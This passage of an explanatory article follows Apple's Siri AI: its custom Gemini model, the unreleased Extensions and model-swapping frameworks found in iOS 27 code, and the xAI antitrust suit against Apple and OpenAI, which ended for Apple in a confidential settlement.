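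Other reporting makes Google's part sound larger. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* describes the main model as a custom version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, under a deal worth roughly $1 billion a year.

Both accounts can be true. A version of Gemini that Google adapted for Apple is not a model Google offers its other customers. Federighi's remark about infrastructure has to be read more generously to be true, because Google owns the machines even if Apple controls the software on them. Someone who heard only his answer might have concluded that Siri AI used no Google machines.

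He also promised, according to Bloomberg, that "Your requests are completely private to you", that they are never stored and that nobody can access them. He presumably meant on Apple's servers, since the Siri app keeps old conversations and Siri AI has been able to recall them since iOS 27.2. Outside researchers can check much of what he said for Apple's servers, unlike for OpenAI's.

None of this fulfils the 2024 remark, because Apple chose Google's technology and users had no say. Users can't select Gemini in Siri for tasks such as coding, connect a Gemini subscription, or have Siri AI use a different company's technology for its own answers. A Gemini option would also send questions to Google's own service, where only a contract would protect them, as with ChatGPT.

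Federighi's account supports this conclusion. He stressed that Siri AI was an Apple product and that people using it were not using Google's Gemini. If so, Siri AI can't also count as the Gemini option he mentioned two years earlier.

### The Extensions framework

Apple came closer to what Federighi had described in 2024 with software it built but did not announce. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that iOS 27 would let other chatbots work with Siri through a feature called Extensions. According to MacRumors' summary of the plan, iPhone users with Anthropic's Claude app or the Gemini app could select it in the Siri settings and then send it questions through Siri. Each AI company would have to add support to its own app, and Apple would provide download links.

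Bloomberg also suggested that Apple had a commercial motive, as it could earn more from AI subscriptions bought through its App Store. That would fit the view that Apple wanted model makers to compete for access to its users.

Bloomberg expected Apple to announce the feature at the keynote on 8 June, but Apple left it out of the keynote and its press releases. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the test version of iOS 27 contained a settings panel and an App Store section for Extensions, and that Apple had switched both off from its servers. Apple had also talked to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about entitlements, the permissions an app needs to use protected parts of the system.

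The Next Web proposed three reasons for the silence. Each is based on reported events, but the link between those events and Apple's decision is the outlet's conjecture, and Apple has given no explanation.

One proposed reason is European regulation. Apple said that week that it would not launch Siri AI in the European Union because its talks with the European Commission over the Digital Markets Act, a law that regulates the largest technology platforms, were unresolved. The Commission had rejected a proposal to let competing assistants use Siri AI's abilities without direct access to sensitive data. The Next Web argues that Apple could hardly let outside AI into Siri while telling regulators that outside access was dangerous. The two positions conflict less than this suggests, because Apple sends ChatGPT a question that the user has approved, whereas the European dispute is about other assistants'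 access to what Siri AI can do on the device.

Another possible explanation is the legal action that OpenAI was considering over the partnership. The Next Web thought that announcing rivals to ChatGPT would have made matters worse. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that Apple itself sued OpenAI that July, accusing it of taking trade secrets. In September, ChatGPT was still built into Siri and Extensions was still off, so a wish to avoid a fight with OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) suggests that if the two companies keep the integration, they will have to run it during the dispute for some time yet.

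The last proposed reason is that Apple wanted attention on its own assistant. It had spent two years rebuilding Siri, and a menu of competitors would have encouraged people to compare Siri with them. Gurman found the test version of Siri useful but buggy, and about level with the leading chatbots of six months earlier. This reason is still a guess about motives, but it seems the most plausible of the three because it would also explain why Apple kept Extensions off after the keynote.

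In September a programmer known as pdfu showed that some of the software already worked. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that pdfu had found private frameworks in iOS 27 and the new macOS. A private framework is code that Apple keeps for its own use and can change or remove without telling outside developers.

TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes two systems, one of which, Model Delegation, puts Claude in the same menu as ChatGPT. On a Mac, pdfu picked Claude and asked for a new entry in the Reminders app. Claude interpreted the request, and Siri then created the reminder because the task needed access to one of Apple's own apps. In another test, Claude produced a CSV file, a simple spreadsheet format that Siri AI could not yet handle.

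The other system would go further than anything Federighi described in 2024 by letting an outside company's model replace the one that Siri AI uses on Apple's servers. Siri would still take the request, carry out any task and present the answer in its own voice or window, but the outside model would do the reasoning. According to TechSpot, pdfu identified OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as one such model, but Apple has not confirmed this.

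TechRadar had compared the 2024 plan to picking a default search engine. The comparison suits this replacement system better than it suits the ChatGPT integration, because people set a default only once. If they could replace the main model, they might approve another company once in Settings and then send it hundreds of requests, perhaps including some that draw on their mail or calendar. Apple would have to decide how much of that personal context to share and how often to ask permission. Its existing prompt was designed for a single question.

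The demonstrations are good evidence that Apple's engineers built these systems, and they match Bloomberg's earlier reporting. They are weaker evidence that Apple will release the systems, since companies often drop features they have built.

TechSpot thought a release was only a matter of time because the Digital Markets Act requires built-in chatbots to offer several models, but this overstates the law. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the Commission has never designated one, as Constantin (2026) points out in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. In a review published in April 2026, the Commission also declined to add AI as a new category. The Act's category for virtual assistants therefore does not yet require Apple to offer Claude or Gemini in Siri, though European regulators may still press the company in other ways.

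Apple released iOS 27.2, the first major update to iOS 27, on 26 October 2026 with improvements to Siri AI. By early December, nobody had reported that Apple had switched Extensions on for the public. ChatGPT was apparently still the only outside chatbot that ordinary users could select in Siri, thirty months after Federighi's remark.

### The antitrust case

By then, Apple had defended its choice of a single chatbot in court. In their August 2025 lawsuit, xAI and X Corp (Musk's social media company) claimed that Apple had integrated ChatGPT exclusively, shutting out competitors. They also accused Apple of featuring ChatGPT in the App Store's list of "Must-Have Apps" while sidelining other chatbots, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. xAI said Apple had refused its request to be included in Apple Intelligence itself, according to MacRumors'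 *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025).

Apple answered on 30 September with an argument close to Federighi's remark. Its lawyers wrote that it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk's xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). Federighi had probably done as much as anyone to publicize that intention. Apple also told the court that "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful", and that people could still use other chatbots through apps and browsers. Both defendants said they had no exclusive deal.

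But BGR's *Judge Rules xAI's Lawsuit Against Apple Can Continue* quotes Apple's argument that it has no duty to work with every chatbot regardless of quality, safety, privacy or commercial terms. BGR thought Apple had reason to be wary of promoting Grok, which had produced racist and antisemitic answers that July. Apple's position is reasonable, but it narrows what Federighi said, because users could choose a model only if Apple had already approved it.

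If the contract left Apple free to add other chatbots, as the defence claims, it can't explain why Apple had added none. Apple may have had trouble agreeing on terms, wanted to finish Siri AI first, or not thought the feature urgent. All of these are lawful reasons for delay, and none would show that Federighi was insincere. But they would mean that ChatGPT was the only chatbot in Apple's software because of Apple's own decisions, not because of the contract.

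Judge Mark Pittman kept the case in Fort Worth, Texas, in October 2025. He told the companies they ought to move their headquarters there if they liked litigating in the city so much, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025) reported that he scheduled the trial for a four-week period beginning 19 October 2026. When he refused to dismiss the case on 13 November, he warned that his order was not a judgment on the merits and left disputes about the facts for later.

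9to5Mac's *Court grants Musk's bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court made Federighi a custodian, a person whose files a party has to search for relevant documents. The court reasoned that he had probably been a key decision maker and might have evidence that nobody else could supply. It rejected the same request for Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive.

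The court also ordered Apple to produce documents from its partnership with Google that mentioned a possible exclusivity clause for an AI provider. These documents could reveal more than the public statements, because they might show whether Apple or Google had considered shutting out other companies. The order doesn't establish that either had done so. Apple had until 17 June to hand over both sets of documents.

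On 14 September 2026, before any trial, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple with prejudice, which means they can't bring them again. Pittman agreed the same day. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports that no terms were disclosed in the filing and that the claims against OpenAI continued. By then xAI had become part of Musk's company SpaceX and was suing under the name SpaceXAI.

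OpenAI asked to read the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the remaining claims against it. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports that Pittman ordered the parties to give him a copy to review in private. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court then decided the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI and kept it confidential.

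Apple has not announced any Grok integration. The ruling is slight evidence that Apple did not promise Grok a place in Siri, since such a promise would seem relevant to whether the ChatGPT deal had shut Grok out. But a court can find a document irrelevant for narrower legal reasons.

The trial did not take place in October as scheduled. A jury in Fort Worth is now due to hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. OpenAI's lead lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also represents the games company Epic in its fight with Apple over the App Store. OpenAI will have to defend the arrangement without Apple, although only Apple could have added a second chatbot to Siri.
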